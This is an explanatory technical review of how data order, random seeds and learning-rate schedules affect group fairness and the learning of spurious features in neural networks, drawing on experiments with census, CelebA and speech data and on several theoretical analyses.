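For Jordan's networks, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The small excess can be used to estimate how much true accuracy varies:

true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × (measured variance − variance from independent errors)

Jordan estimates that true accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.033 points, which makes its variance about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set. This result required training to convergence, since after only four epochs the standard deviation was 0.56 points on the test set and 0.52 points in true accuracy.

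The same formula applies to a group. Suppose that a fifth of its test examples are borderline, each classified correctly in half of all runs, independently of the others, and that the results for the rest never change. The variance of the group's accuracy is then 0.2 × 0.25/n, or 0.05/n, where n is the number of test examples in the group. With 200 examples, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, and the best and worst of 50 runs would typically be about 7 points apart. With 5,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.3 points and the typical range is 1.4 points. A small group's measured accuracy can therefore vary widely between runs even if every run would be equally accurate on new members of the group.

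Jordan also derives an approximation for tasks with two classes, in which the variance is about the error rate divided by 2n. It requires the runs' predictions to be calibrated, meaning that among examples that 30% of runs classify as positive, about 30% really are positive. This cannot hold within a group such as women earning more than $50,000, where every example is positive by definition. For such groups, researchers need the full formula and each example's error rate across runs.

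Ganesh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the gaps of networks that shared a data order but had different initial weights. Independent flips cannot explain this, because they would leave the gaps of any two runs unrelated, even if the runs shared an order. The order must have pushed the networks' predictions in the same direction. Independent flips would also cause little variation in a test set as large as theirs, which had about 39,000 people. Even a group making up a tenth of it would have a standard deviation of only about 0.36 points in the borderline example above.

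But the 0.94 correlation does not show that an order's effect on the gap carries over to new people, because every run used the same test set. Suppose the order completely determined the final model, and each order changed the decisions for a different set of borderline people. Across the whole population, those changes might cancel out, leaving the true gap the same for every order. In a limited test set, they would not cancel exactly. Runs with the same order would then show the same gap on that test set, giving a perfect correlation, even though a new sample of people could give a different result. In a later experiment by Ganesh and colleagues, orders chosen for their gap on one set of people moved the gap the same way on another set, which is better evidence that the effect carries over.

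Jordan's reassuring result also does not extend to test data unlike the training data. The true accuracy of 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar test images but 0.257 points on sketches. A minority group in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label resembles such data, because the pattern that works for most training examples fails there. Seeds may therefore cause real differences for these groups even when they barely affect the average, though Jordan did not test groups.

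*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) similarly found that data order and initial weights did not affect accuracy on familiar data, but affected accuracy on unfamiliar data by about the same amount as each other. In extreme cases, changing one of them altered accuracy on unfamiliar data by more than 90 points, far more than test noise could explain.

The speech recognition experiment by Ginjala and colleagues provides some evidence of real differences between training runs for groups of people. For Black speakers, the spread across six seeds was 2.7 times as wide as the bootstrap interval, which estimates the uncertainty from the limited sample of recordings by repeatedly resampling them. If errors flipped independently from recording to recording, the spread would not exceed this uncertainty, so some of it is probably real, although dropout as well as shuffling may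 have caused it.

Not every system varies this much. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) repeated a bias correction for an early warning system with 20 seeds, and every group measure for gender and residency stayed the same. The only change for age was in a group of 778 people of unknown age, whose false positive rate varied by at most 0.005. But the method corrects predictions after training and chooses which group to favour by group size, which does not depend on the seed, so the result is weak evidence about the stability of training.

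### Averaging several runs

If runs make different errors, averaging their predictions should remove some of those errors. Ko and colleagues tested this by averaging the predictions of groups of networks, called ensembles. The networks had the same design and training data but different initial weights, batch orders and random image changes. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of 20 networks raised accuracy from 92.0% to 94.2% on the ten best classes and from 49.7% to 59.1% on the ten worst. Average accuracy stopped improving much after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes kept rising with larger ensembles.

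Some of that gain may come from how the researchers chose the worst classes. They used a single network's results, and classes that did badly partly by chance would tend to do better with any other network. This problem doesn't affect their test on CelebA, where they defined the minority group in advance. There, an ensemble of 20 networks raised accuracy at recognising hair colour from 92.02% to 94.04% overall and from 9.44% to 21.80% for blond men.

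The standard CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so this is an improvement from 17 correct answers to about 39. The size of the gain is uncertain with so few people, and the starting network may have been unusually poor. If the gain is real, some of the errors on blond men varied from run to run. But the ensemble still misclassified 78% of them, so averaging could not remove most of the errors.

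Ko and colleagues also built ensembles that varied only some sources of randomness. In most combinations of dataset and network, varying only the batch order gave the smallest gap between the best and worst classes, smaller than varying everything. For blond men, varying both the initial weights and the batch order did as well as or better than varying everything. Shuffling alone can therefore produce useful variety, but the results don't show that it is the only source that can.

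### An experiment that could settle the question

Most of these experiments vary one source of randomness while holding the others at a single value. That makes it hard to separate the effect of order from its interaction with the initial weights. Suppose the fairness gap for initial weights i and order j is

gap_ij = average + a_i + b_j + c_ij

Here a_i is the consistent effect of the initial weights, b_j is the consistent effect of the order, and c_ij is the effect that depends on the combination of the two. If A, B and C are the variances of these three parts, varying only the order gives a variance of B + C, and varying only the initial weights gives A + C. When C is much larger than A and B, both experiments show nearly the full variation, as Summers and Dinneen found. When B is much larger than A and C, shuffling causes most of the variation, as Ganesh and colleagues found.

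Adding the results of separate experiments would count C twice. For example, in *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, varying only the training noise produced 77% of the full standard deviation, varying only the initial weights produced 67%, and varying only the data order produced 51%. Combining these as if they were independent gives a total standard deviation that is 14% too high.

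A better experiment would combine, say, 20 sets of initial weights with 20 orders, for 400 runs. Other random choices would have their own fixed seeds, and a few exact repeats would measure the effect of rounding. Summers and Dinneen thought that running every combination of their seeds would take too much computation, but using only two sources of randomness and a small network would make it feasible. Researchers could run the experiment on census records and on images, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. They should also save individual predictions to check whether runs with similar fairness gaps misclassify the same people.

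To separate real differences between runs from test noise, the researchers would randomly split the people in the test set into two halves and calculate each run's gap on both. The covariance between the two gaps across runs estimates the variance of the true gap, because the chance composition of one half is unrelated to that of the other. This works for signed differences in true and false positive rates. It doesn't work for the average odds gap, which uses absolute values, so a chance difference in either direction becomes a positive gap.

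Even this would not remove all the uncertainty about any one model's gap. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains that repeating runs of a language model test on the same questions does not measure the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A fairness study has the same uncertainty from its choice of test people, so it should also report an interval based on resampling them. For a small minority group, collecting more test examples may be more useful than training more networks.

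## The last batches set the accuracy of each group

In the networks that Ganesh and colleagues trained on census data, the most recent batches largely determined the fairness gap, regardless of earlier training. To show this, they took 1,000 checkpoints from between epochs 100 and 300 of 50 runs on ACSIncome, which varied in both initial weights and shuffling. They then fine-tuned (continued training) every checkpoint on the same sequence of batches.

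The researchers took the sequence from a separately trained model, using the last batches of the epoch that left it with its smallest average odds gap between men and women. They took a second sequence from the epoch with the largest gap. The sequences were up to 200 batches long, less than a fifth of the 1,070 batches in an epoch. The longer the shared sequence, the closer together the checkpoints' gaps became. The gaps settled at a low value after batches from the best epoch and at a high value after batches from the worst.

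The researchers chose the best and worst epochs using a validation set, which held a tenth of the records and was separate from the training and test sets. They then measured the gaps on the test set, so the effect carried over from one sample of people to another.

In a further experiment, all the checkpoints trained for one epoch in the same random order. Their gaps also moved close together, so the order did not have to be unusual. In another, the researchers picked the shared batches at random instead of from the end of the best or worst epoch. The gaps converged again, but not on the best or worst values. Any shared batches make the models more alike, but their final gap depends on which batches they share.

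It is less clear why networks with different initial weights respond so similarly. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that paths of low loss may connect separately trained networks, or that such networks may compute the same function with their internal units rearranged. They tested neither idea. A simpler possibility is that a few batches can raise or lower a network's output for all women at once. Sex is one of the ten census features, so this change doesn't require the network to relearn how education or occupation relates to income.

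### Choosing the mix at the end of an epoch

If the latest batches matter most, a developer should be able to control group accuracy by choosing which records go in them. Ganesh and colleagues ordered the training data this way without adding, removing or repeating any records. They fixed a ratio between the four groups and filled batches in that ratio until one group ran out. They put the leftover records, in random order, at the start of the epoch and these batches at the end.

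Suppose a dataset has 36,000 records, and one woman in three earns more than $50,000. The table shows two orders of the training data, one with equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women in the last batches and one with a ratio of 1:3. The share of women and the mix of incomes among men stay the same in these batches.

| Group | Whole dataset | 1:1 order, start | 1:1 order, end | 1:3 order, start | 1:3 order, end |
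|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, high income | 5,400 | 0 | 5,400 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Women, low income | 10,800 | 5,400 | 5,400 | 0 | 10,800 |
| Men, high income | 9,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Men, low income | 10,800 | 3,600 | 7,200 | 1,200 | 9,600 |
| Total | 36,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 4,000 | 32,000 |

The "end" here covers two thirds of the epoch in the first order and eight ninths in the second, so these orders are a much larger intervention than the 200 shared batches of the previous experiment.

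Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 converged models for one epoch on orders of this kind, with ratios of high-earning to low-earning women from 0.1 to 10. In other orders, they varied the ratio among men. The ratio controlled the trade-off between the groups' accuracies. Overall accuracy fell noticeably at extreme ratios but changed little in the middle of the range. The researchers plot these results without listing the accuracies. They found the same pattern on ACSEmployment and CelebA, and on ACSIncome with smaller batches, a higher learning rate or a larger network.

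Probability theory can explain this trade-off. For a woman with features x, such as her age and occupation, the odds of a high income are

odds given x = (high-earning women ÷ low-earning women) × (frequency of x among high earners ÷ frequency of x among low earners)

Both frequencies are measured among women. Reordering the data changes the first factor in the final stretch but leaves the second roughly the same, provided the women in that stretch are typical of their groups. A network trained with the logistic loss learns to output the logarithm of these odds. In the example, changing the ratio from 1:2 to 1:1 doubles the odds for every woman, which raises the ideal output by log 2, or about 0.69.

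The original model might give a woman a 40% chance of a high income. If the model adapts fully to the final stretch, her chance becomes 57% after the 1:1 order and 31% after the 1:3 order. The 1:1 order in effect lowers the cutoff for women from 50% to 33% on the original scale, while the 1:3 order raises it to 60%. With a lower cutoff, the model recognises more high-earning women but also misclassifies more low-earning women.

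This would also explain why moderate ratios reduce overall accuracy so little. The first predictions to change are for people near the cutoff, where the model was almost equally likely to be right either way. At a ratio of 10:1, however, the cutoff in the example falls to about 5%, so the model would label nearly every woman a high earner.

If this explanation is right, the last batches mostly shift the model's decision boundary for each group, without helping it tell high earners from low earners within a group. A developer could then achieve much the same result by setting a separate cutoff for women after training. Ganesh and colleagues did not compare their data orders with this alternative.

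### EqualOrder and AdvOrder

Ganesh and colleagues gave names to two of these orders. EqualOrder ends with high-earning and low-earning women in a ratio of 1:1, and AdvOrder, short for adversarial order, ends with them in a ratio of 1:3. They applied each for one epoch to models that had already converged under one of three methods:

- Plain training, with no correction for bias.
- Reweighing, which gives each combination of sex and income a weight in the loss that depends on how common it is in the dataset.
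- An equalised-odds loss, which adds a penalty for differences between men's and women's error rates.

With plain training, a single epoch of EqualOrder reduced the average odds gap to a level competitive with the two bias-reduction methods. AdvOrder significantly widened the gap compared with training without reordering but preserved overall accuracy, so a developer who monitored only overall accuracy could miss the increase in bias. The gaps in ordinary runs ranged from roughly 6% to 9%. The researchers again plot the results of the two orders without listing the values.

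Reweighing did not protect against AdvOrder. Combining reweighing with EqualOrder overcorrected, so the gap grew and the model was now unfair to the majority.

The invented dataset above shows how this can happen. The standard formula for reweighing divides the share of records that a group would have if sex and income were unrelated by the share it actually has. In the example, this gives high-earning women a weight of 1.2 and low-earning women 0.9, while high-earning men get 0.88 and low-earning men 1.1. Multiplying these weights by the numbers in the final stretch gives the ratio of high to low earners that the loss reflects:

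| Training | Ratio for women | Ratio for men | Women's ratio ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Plain, then EqualOrder | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Plain, then AdvOrder | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Reweighing | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Reweighing, then EqualOrder | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Reweighing, then AdvOrder | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A value of 1 in the last column means that the mix of incomes gives neither sex an advantage. Reweighing alone produces this value. Adding EqualOrder doubles the women's ratio, which leaves a larger imbalance than plain training did, in the opposite direction. These numbers follow the pattern of the experiment, including the result that reweighing does not cancel AdvOrder, but they are not average odds gaps, which also depend on how well the features separate high earners from low earners.

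The equalised-odds loss limited the damage from AdvOrder better, though the gap still increased. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to the penalty responding to the model's current errors, whereas the weights in reweighing stay fixed. A developer who combines corrections should also check the direction of the gap, because the average odds gap does not show which sex is at a disadvantage.

### Using epochs in place of runs

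Ganesh and colleagues propose using the epochs of one run to estimate how much fairness varies between runs. The influence of recent batches supports this shortcut. If a model's gap between groups depends mainly on the last few hundred batches, and the data is reshuffled every epoch, each epoch ends with a new random draw of those batches. The gap after epoch 250 in one run is then a random draw much like the gap after epoch 300 in another.

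Ganesh and colleagues compared the distribution of gaps across 200 runs at epoch 300 with the distribution within a single run between epochs 100 and 300. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The largest difference between the two cumulative distributions was 0.07, which gives a p-value of 0.712. If the underlying distributions were identical, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 71% of the time. The researchers incorrectly describe the p-value as the probability that the distributions are identical.

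The test could also have missed a moderate difference, because with about 200 gaps on each side, only a difference above roughly 0.14 would be significant at the usual 5% level. It also assumes that the gaps are independent, which may not be quite true of successive epochs in one run. The plots add some support, since the distributions looked similar for three stopping points and three single runs. The researchers found similar agreement on ACSEmployment and CelebA.

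Developers might also use the shortcut to search for an unusually fair model. Ganesh and colleagues found that the smallest gap in the last 50 epochs of one run was about as small as the smallest gap among the final models of 50 runs, which took 50 times as much training. However, they selected and scored these models on the same test set, so the smallest gaps were probably partly due to luck. Developers should choose the checkpoint using one set of people and report its gap on another.

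The shortcut can fail if a training program repeats one order in every epoch. Every epoch then ends with the same batches, so the gap may hardly change within a run even though it would differ under another order. The shortcut also misses lasting differences between runs, such as those that arise when networks settle into different valleys of the loss surface.

### Whether the effect needs a high learning rate

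A formula in Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, shows how the learning rate affects the influence of recent data. It estimates how much the final loss on a test example would change if the program left out one training example at step t:

change in loss ≈ η_t × g_test · [(I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) … (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1})] g_t

Here η_t is the learning rate at step t, g_t is the gradient of the training example and g_test is the gradient of the test example on the final model. I is the identity matrix, and each H is the Hessian of a later batch. The training example's influence is proportional to the learning rate at its step, and later steps usually shrink it. Under a constant learning rate, the last examples have the fewest later steps to shrink their influence. If the rate falls towards zero, those examples barely move the weights.

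A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Take a single direction in which the loss has constant curvature, and suppose that each step at the full learning rate removes 1.15% of any earlier difference. The last 200 batches then account for 90% of the total influence under a constant rate, which would be enough to explain the shared-batch experiment. The other rows of the table assume that the rate falls in a straight line to zero:

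| Learning rate | Influence of last 200 batches | Influence of last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% | nearly 100% |
| Falls over all 300 epochs | 0.07% | 2% |
| Constant, then falls over the last epoch | 19% | 99.8% |

If the learning rate falls over the whole run, the most influential batch comes about five epochs before the end, and the influence is spread over many differently shuffled epochs, so the order of the last epoch would matter very little. If the learning rate falls only over the last epoch, the final 200 batches lose most of their influence, but the epoch as a whole still determines the result. EqualOrder might still work in that case, because its balanced stretch covers much of the epoch.

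The census experiments are consistent with this calculation. When Ganesh and colleagues lowered the constant learning rate tenfold to 0.0001, or increased the batch size from 128 to 1,024, fairness could eventually become stable. But training was much slower, and overall performance was still noticeably worse after 1,000 epochs. In Sweeney's comparison of mixtures of mathematics and code, quadrupling the learning rate made the standard deviation of the loss across shuffles 3.8 times as large.

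*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports the clearest test of a falling learning rate, using a language model with 630 million weights that had already trained on web text. The researchers continued its training on a mixture of web text and mathematics, keeping the total amount of each fixed and varying when the mathematics appeared. With a constant learning rate, the final loss on mathematics was lowest when all the mathematics came at the end, but when the rate fell throughout this stage, it worked better to introduce the mathematics earlier and mix it with web text. The same reversal occurred with a different type of language model and with different amounts of mathematics.

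In all 19 series of runs that varied when the learning rate fell, the loss was lowest when the rate stayed high after the mathematics data was added and fell only over the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps. The researchers think a high rate lets the new data change the model a lot, and a brief fall then reduces the noise. This suggests that a final stretch of balanced data should begin well before the learning rate falls, though the experiment measured loss on a subject, not the accuracy of groups.

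Two other reports on language models fit this account. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that raising the share of carefully selected data in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then fell. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training, the model scored slightly worse than without the increase. The researchers suspect that the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt, but they have not yet tested this.

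*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that ordering data helps most when the learning rate falls during training. The schedule it describes holds the rate constant for a long period before lowering it to zero, so it resembles the last row of the table more than the middle one. The result therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the idea that order effects need a constant rate. A falling rate changes which part of the order matters most, but it does not remove the effect of order.

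An example's influence also depends on the data that follows it. Wang and colleagues trained a language model in a single pass and found that, after an initial period of high influence, later data had more influence through most of training. They divided each score by the learning rate, so the scores leave out the direct effect of a falling rate. They also showed that an example loses the most influence when similar examples follow it. An early example of a rare kind may therefore keep its influence longer than one of a common kind. In EqualOrder, by contrast, all the high-earning women come in the final batches, where they have the most effect.

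### Larger networks and later research

Few researchers have followed up on these findings. None of the later studies discussed here repeats the shared-batch experiment or tests EqualOrder and AdvOrder on a new system. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) says the relationship between data order and variation in performance is under-explored.

There is more evidence that predictions for small groups are unstable. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) compared many models of similar quality on photographs of faces. The share of people who received inconsistent predictions was twice as high in the Asian group as in any other racial group, and the study links such differences to under-representation. In a test on online comments, 68% of those mentioning Muslims could be labelled toxic or non-toxic depending on the model chosen. Such instability can have many causes, so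 these results do not show that the last batches were responsible.

Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small networks. They attribute the immediate effect of data order to large changes at each step, and ask whether it would persist with the lower learning rates or larger batches typical of very large models. Their larger network had a wider spread of fairness gaps than the standard one, and reordering the data still controlled its group accuracies. Size alone therefore does not seem to remove the effect, but even this network is tiny by current standards.

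The closest evidence for a large model comes from Ginjala and colleagues' experiments on a speech recognition system with about 2 billion weights. They measured the gap between the highest and lowest error rates among ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. When they combined three seeds with three levels of audio compression, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8.3%. Compression accounted for most of the variation in the gaps by gender and age.

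Ginjala and colleagues started all runs from identical weights, so the seed could act only through data order and dropout. With dropout switched off, 78% of the standard deviation in the ethnicity gap remained, as did 92% to 96% for three other measures. Data order is therefore the likely main cause, though they did not control small rounding differences in the hardware. The seed had less influence with 960 hours of more varied speech than with 460 hours. It caused a larger spread than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons at 460 hours, but in only 6 at 960 hours. The researchers did not vary the final batches separately, so the experiment supports an effect of data order in a large model but does not show whether that effect comes from the end of training.

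## Why spurious features are often learned first, even from shuffled data

Shuffling the training data hardly changes the mix of examples in a typical batch. Of the 1,000 invented birds in the first section, 950 have the usual background, so a random batch of 100 contains about 95 of them and five exceptions. Whichever random seed is used for shuffling, almost every batch therefore pushes the classifier towards using the background.

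The size of this push is easy to calculate for a linear classifier with two features, one for the background and one for the bird itself. Each feature equals +1 when it points to "waterbird" and −1 when it points to "landbird". At the start, the classifier gives each label a probability of ½. With the logistic loss, each example pushes a feature's weight by ½, up if the feature agrees with the label and down if it doesn't. The background agrees with 95% of the labels, so the average push on its weight is ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45. The bird feature agrees with every label, so the average push on its weight is 0.50.

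If the two features were equally strong, the classifier would learn the core feature slightly faster. Spurious features are often learned first because they are stronger or simpler. If the background values are s times as large, the gradient on their weight is s times as large, and each change in that weight has s times the effect on the output. The background's contribution to the output therefore grows s² times as fast, and s = 1.06 is enough for it to grow faster than the core feature's.

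The pushes change as the classifier learns. With the logistic loss, the size of an example's push is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label. Suppose the classifier uses only the background, and the pushes on that weight cancel. It then gives the wrong label a probability of 5% for each majority bird and 95% for each minority bird, because 950 × 0.05 equals 50 × 0.95. Both groups still push the bird feature's weight upwards, but the average push is now only 0.095, or 19% of its starting value. In general, if λ is the minority's share of the data, the push falls to 4λ(1 − λ) of what it would be without the spurious feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derive this formula in *Complexity Matters* for a network that has already learned the spurious feature.

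The classifier can therefore still learn the core feature, but more slowly. Several mathematical models of what happens next give different predictions about whether the classifier recovers.

### A linear classifier that recovers

*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case in which it does. Each example is a point in d dimensions, drawn from one of two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds on opposite sides of the origin. A fixed linear rule, called the teacher, sets the label and serves as the core feature. The direction from one cloud to the other is the spurious feature, because each cloud contains more of one label than of the other. The classifier is linear and trains on one new example at a time, with squared loss and a constant learning rate.

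The classifier sees each example only once, which the first section calls stream learning, so it has no chance to memorise anything. Jain and colleagues prove that as d grows, the classifier's random path approaches a fixed curve. In that limit, any two random orders of the examples give the same path, so the model still learns some features before others, but it makes no difference which random order it sees.

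Jain and colleagues find two timescales:

time to follow the spurious feature ≈ 1 / (η(v + Δ))

time to learn the core feature ≈ 1 / (ηΔ)

Here η sets the step size, v measures the distance between the clouds, and Δ is the variance within them. One unit of time is d examples. The first of the two times is always shorter because the inputs vary most along the line between the clouds, and gradient steps on squared loss fit the directions of greatest variation first.

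In the main example, v is 16, Δ is 0.1 and η is 0.5, which gives times of 0.12 for the spurious feature and 20 for the core feature. With 1,000 dimensions, that would be about 124 and 20,000 examples. The spurious feature alone classifies 90% of examples correctly. The classifier first aligns almost perfectly with the spurious feature, then moves away from it until it is almost perfectly aligned with the teacher.

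Two properties of the model make this recovery possible. First, the loss has a single minimum, close to the teacher's rule, which labels every example correctly. Second, a linear classifier with squared loss learns each direction of variation at its own rate, so fitting the spurious feature barely slows the learning of the core feature. With the logistic loss, fitting the spurious feature slows that learning a great deal, as the bird calculation showed.

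### Three phases of bias

Jain and colleagues also treat the two clouds as two populations with slightly different teachers, and define bias as the difference in loss between them. In this setup, the population the classifier favours can change during training, sometimes twice.

In the simplest case, both populations are centred on the origin. In one example, 80% of the data come from a population with variance 0.1 and 20% from one with variance 1. At first, the loss falls faster for the population with the greater variance, here the smaller one, by a factor of about √10, or 3.2. In the long run, if the learning rate is small, training favours the population with the larger product of share and standard deviation. This product is 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.25 for the larger population and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for the smaller one, so the two loss curves cross.

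The two populations' losses cross because the weights grow during training. The weights start small, which suits the more variable population because its inputs are larger. As the weights grow past the best size for that population, its loss rises again while the other population's loss keeps falling.

This particular crossing would not appear in the two populations' accuracy, because in this case the average direction of the weights stays the same if they start from zero, and multiplying all of a linear classifier's weights by the same positive number changes none of its decisions. Evidence that the more accurate group can change therefore has to come from the richer cases and from experiments.

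When the clouds have different centres, an earlier phase appears, in which the classifier gains by guessing each population's usual label. In another example, one population supplies 75% of the data:

| Phase | What matters most | Larger population | Smaller population | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Imbalance of labels | 67% positive | 56% positive | Larger |
| Second | Variance | 0.1 | 0.5 | Smaller |
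| Final | Share × standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.18 | Larger |

Neither the start nor the end of training would reveal the middle phase.

Jain and colleagues then tested these predictions on networks that break the model's assumptions. On artificial data, networks with two to five layers showed both crossings, and for a two-layer network the crossings appeared in error rates as well as losses. Penalising large weights reversed the final preference, as the theory predicts, because small weights suit the more variable population. The final bias therefore depends on the training settings as well as the data.

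The next test trained a two-layer network to detect whether handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset were rotated. The digits 0 to 4 formed one group and 5 to 9 the other. One group made up only 10% of the data, but the researchers made its pixel values five times as large. Averaged over 100 runs, the network did better on this smaller group at first and on the larger group later. The extra early phase appeared when rotation was also more common in one group than in the other.

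The researchers sorted eight of CIFAR-10's ten classes into a brighter and a dimmer group, using brightness as a proxy for variance. When the dimmer group supplied 80% of the examples, the network was biased towards the brighter group at first and the dimmer one later. Varying the groups' shares barely changed the training curves until late in training, as the theory predicts.

The CelebA test is the closest to ordinary practice. The researchers trained only a new final layer on top of a pretrained network and tried randomly chosen pairs of attributes, using one as the label and the other to define the groups. For some pairs, such as recognising eyeglasses on people with and without bags under their eyes, the group with the higher accuracy changed during training. For several other pairs, it did not. The published plots cover only selected pairs where it changed, with four runs each, so they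 show that the change happens on real photographs but not how often.

### Separating majority from minority in the first epochs

For networks with a hidden layer, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove how fast each feature's contribution grows at the start. They assume a wide two-layer network with squared loss, many more examples than input dimensions, and inputs that are the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature at right angles to it, and random noise. Every step uses the whole training set, so presentation order plays no part, just as in the analysis by Deng and colleagues behind one of the training methods discussed later. During an initial stretch, the network behaves almost like a linear model, and the contributions to the output for waterbirds grow in proportion to

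core feature: (strength of core)² × waterbirds ÷ all examples

spurious feature: (strength of background)² × (waterbirds on water − landbirds on water) ÷ all examples

For the 1,000 birds, the fractions are 0.50 and 0.45, the same as in the linear calculation above.

The network's outputs for the two groups within a class therefore soon diverge. A water background raises the output for a waterbird, and a land background lowers it. If the majority is large enough to outweigh the noise, the outputs alone can be used to separate the two groups, without background labels.

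A second theorem describes the network at the end of the near-linear stage. It also assumes that the classes are balanced and that the minority's share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. At that point, the core feature contributes at most about √2 × R_s/R_c to the output for a majority example, where R_s and R_c are the noise-to-strength ratios of the spurious and core features. If the background's ratio is a tenth of the bird's, the bird contributes at most about 0.14, on a scale where the right output is 1 or −1. Yang and colleagues argue that the network keeps relying on the background afterwards because its loss on most examples is already close to zero, but the theorem does not cover that period.

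Experiments by Yang and colleagues support the idea that a network's outputs separate the groups early in training. In a version of MNIST where 99.5% of the training digits in each class shared a colour, colour almost entirely determined the network's output on majority examples up to the second epoch. At the end of standard training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. On Waterbirds, they clustered the images by a pretrained network's outputs after two epochs of training, then sampled the smaller clusters more often. This raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 91.6%, which suggests that the clusters were related to the real groups.

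They also trained a network from scratch on nine broad classes of photographs for which nobody had identified a spurious feature. By epoch 8, the network had linked green leaves with insects, and it misclassified many frogs as insects. It still relied on the leaves at the end of training.

### Core features that are harder to learn

In the models described so far, the core feature is about as simple as the spurious one. Qiu and colleagues varied the complexity of both. Their inputs are strings of bits, each +1 or −1, and a typical feature is a parity, which is the product of several bits. A parity is useful only when the network combines all the right bits, so longer parities are much harder to learn. In one series of experiments, the label was the parity of ten bits, and the parity of four other bits agreed with it 90% of the time. At random starting weights, the gradient for the four-bit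 parity is larger than the gradient for the ten-bit parity by a factor that grows roughly with the cube of the string's length.

The researchers trained small two-layer networks on a continual supply of new examples. The networks took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious one was simpler or agreed with the label more often. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one slowed learning substantially. With this unlimited data, the networks still eventually learned the core feature completely, even when the spurious one agreed with the label 99% of the time. With limited data, slower learning led to worse final performance.

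The spurious feature remained after recovery. Different hidden units learned the two features, and when the correlation was strong, the units for the spurious feature kept most of their weight. A classifier that has learned to recognise birds may therefore still give some weight to backgrounds.

Qiu and colleagues also found cases without this early separation. When both features were staircase functions, which a network can learn one piece at a time, the network learned them simultaneously. Two methods for finding minority examples early in training, including that of Yang and colleagues, then did badly. The overlap between the examples they selected and the true minority (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) stayed below a half. Qiu and colleagues argue that benchmarks such as Waterbirds make these methods look more reliable than they are, because the spurious features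 in those benchmarks are much simpler than the core features.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the most complete proof of persistence. The label depends on whether the first two bits of the input differ (exclusive or, XOR), so neither bit is useful alone. The third bit is the spurious feature, which matches the label except in a minority of examples, whose share is λ. The other d − 3 bits are noise. The proof covers a two-layer network with both layers trained using the logistic loss on batches of new examples. Earlier proofs often simplified training, for example by fixing one layer at a time.

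The theorem requires small starting weights, a small learning rate η and large batches. Its most restrictive assumption is that the minority's share shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of dimensions d grows. Training lasts about (log d)/η steps, which would be enough to learn XOR if the third bit carried no information. At the end, accuracy is close to 100% on the majority and close to 0% on the minority.

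The proof divides training into three stages:

- In a very short first stage, each hidden unit's weight on the spurious bit takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that the two reinforce each other.
- The weight on the spurious bit then grows exponentially. The weight on the core feature grows at a similar percentage rate, but the initial gradient that gets it started is smaller by a factor of about √d.
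- In the last and longest stage, the network's outputs for the majority are already far on the right side. If their average distance from zero is γ, the push from these examples shrinks roughly as exp(−γ), and the growth of the core feature shrinks with it.

The few minority examples have large errors, but in this setting there are too few of them to make up the difference.

The last stage can end differently if the minority's share stays fixed as d grows. The spurious weight stops growing when γ reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), the same balance point as in the bird calculation, while minority examples keep moving the network towards the core feature. In simulations with a large enough minority, some hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the spurious feature.

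LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a formula for when the core feature overtakes the spurious one in a single idealised hidden unit. The table applies it to a unit whose core weight starts at 0.01. The middle column comes from the formula of Qiu and colleagues:

| Minority share | Remaining push on core feature | Time to overtake (steps × learning rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 11 |
| 10% | 36% | 13 |
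| 5% | 19% | 18 |
| 1% | 4% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 404 |

The times are useful only for comparison. With a 10% minority, the idealised unit recovers almost as fast as it does with 25%, but in a simulation of a whole network the core feature remained heavily suppressed.

### Why some models recover and others do not

| Model | Core feature | Minority share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Linear, always right | 10% | Learned after a delay |
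| Yang and colleagues | Near-linear, noisier than the spurious feature | Shrinks towards zero | Contributes little when the analysis stops |
| Qiu and colleagues | Parity of many bits | Fixed, as low as 1% | Learned after a longer delay |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar, theorem | XOR | Shrinks towards zero | Suppressed when the analysis stops |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar, simulations | XOR | Fixed and large enough | Learned by some hidden units |

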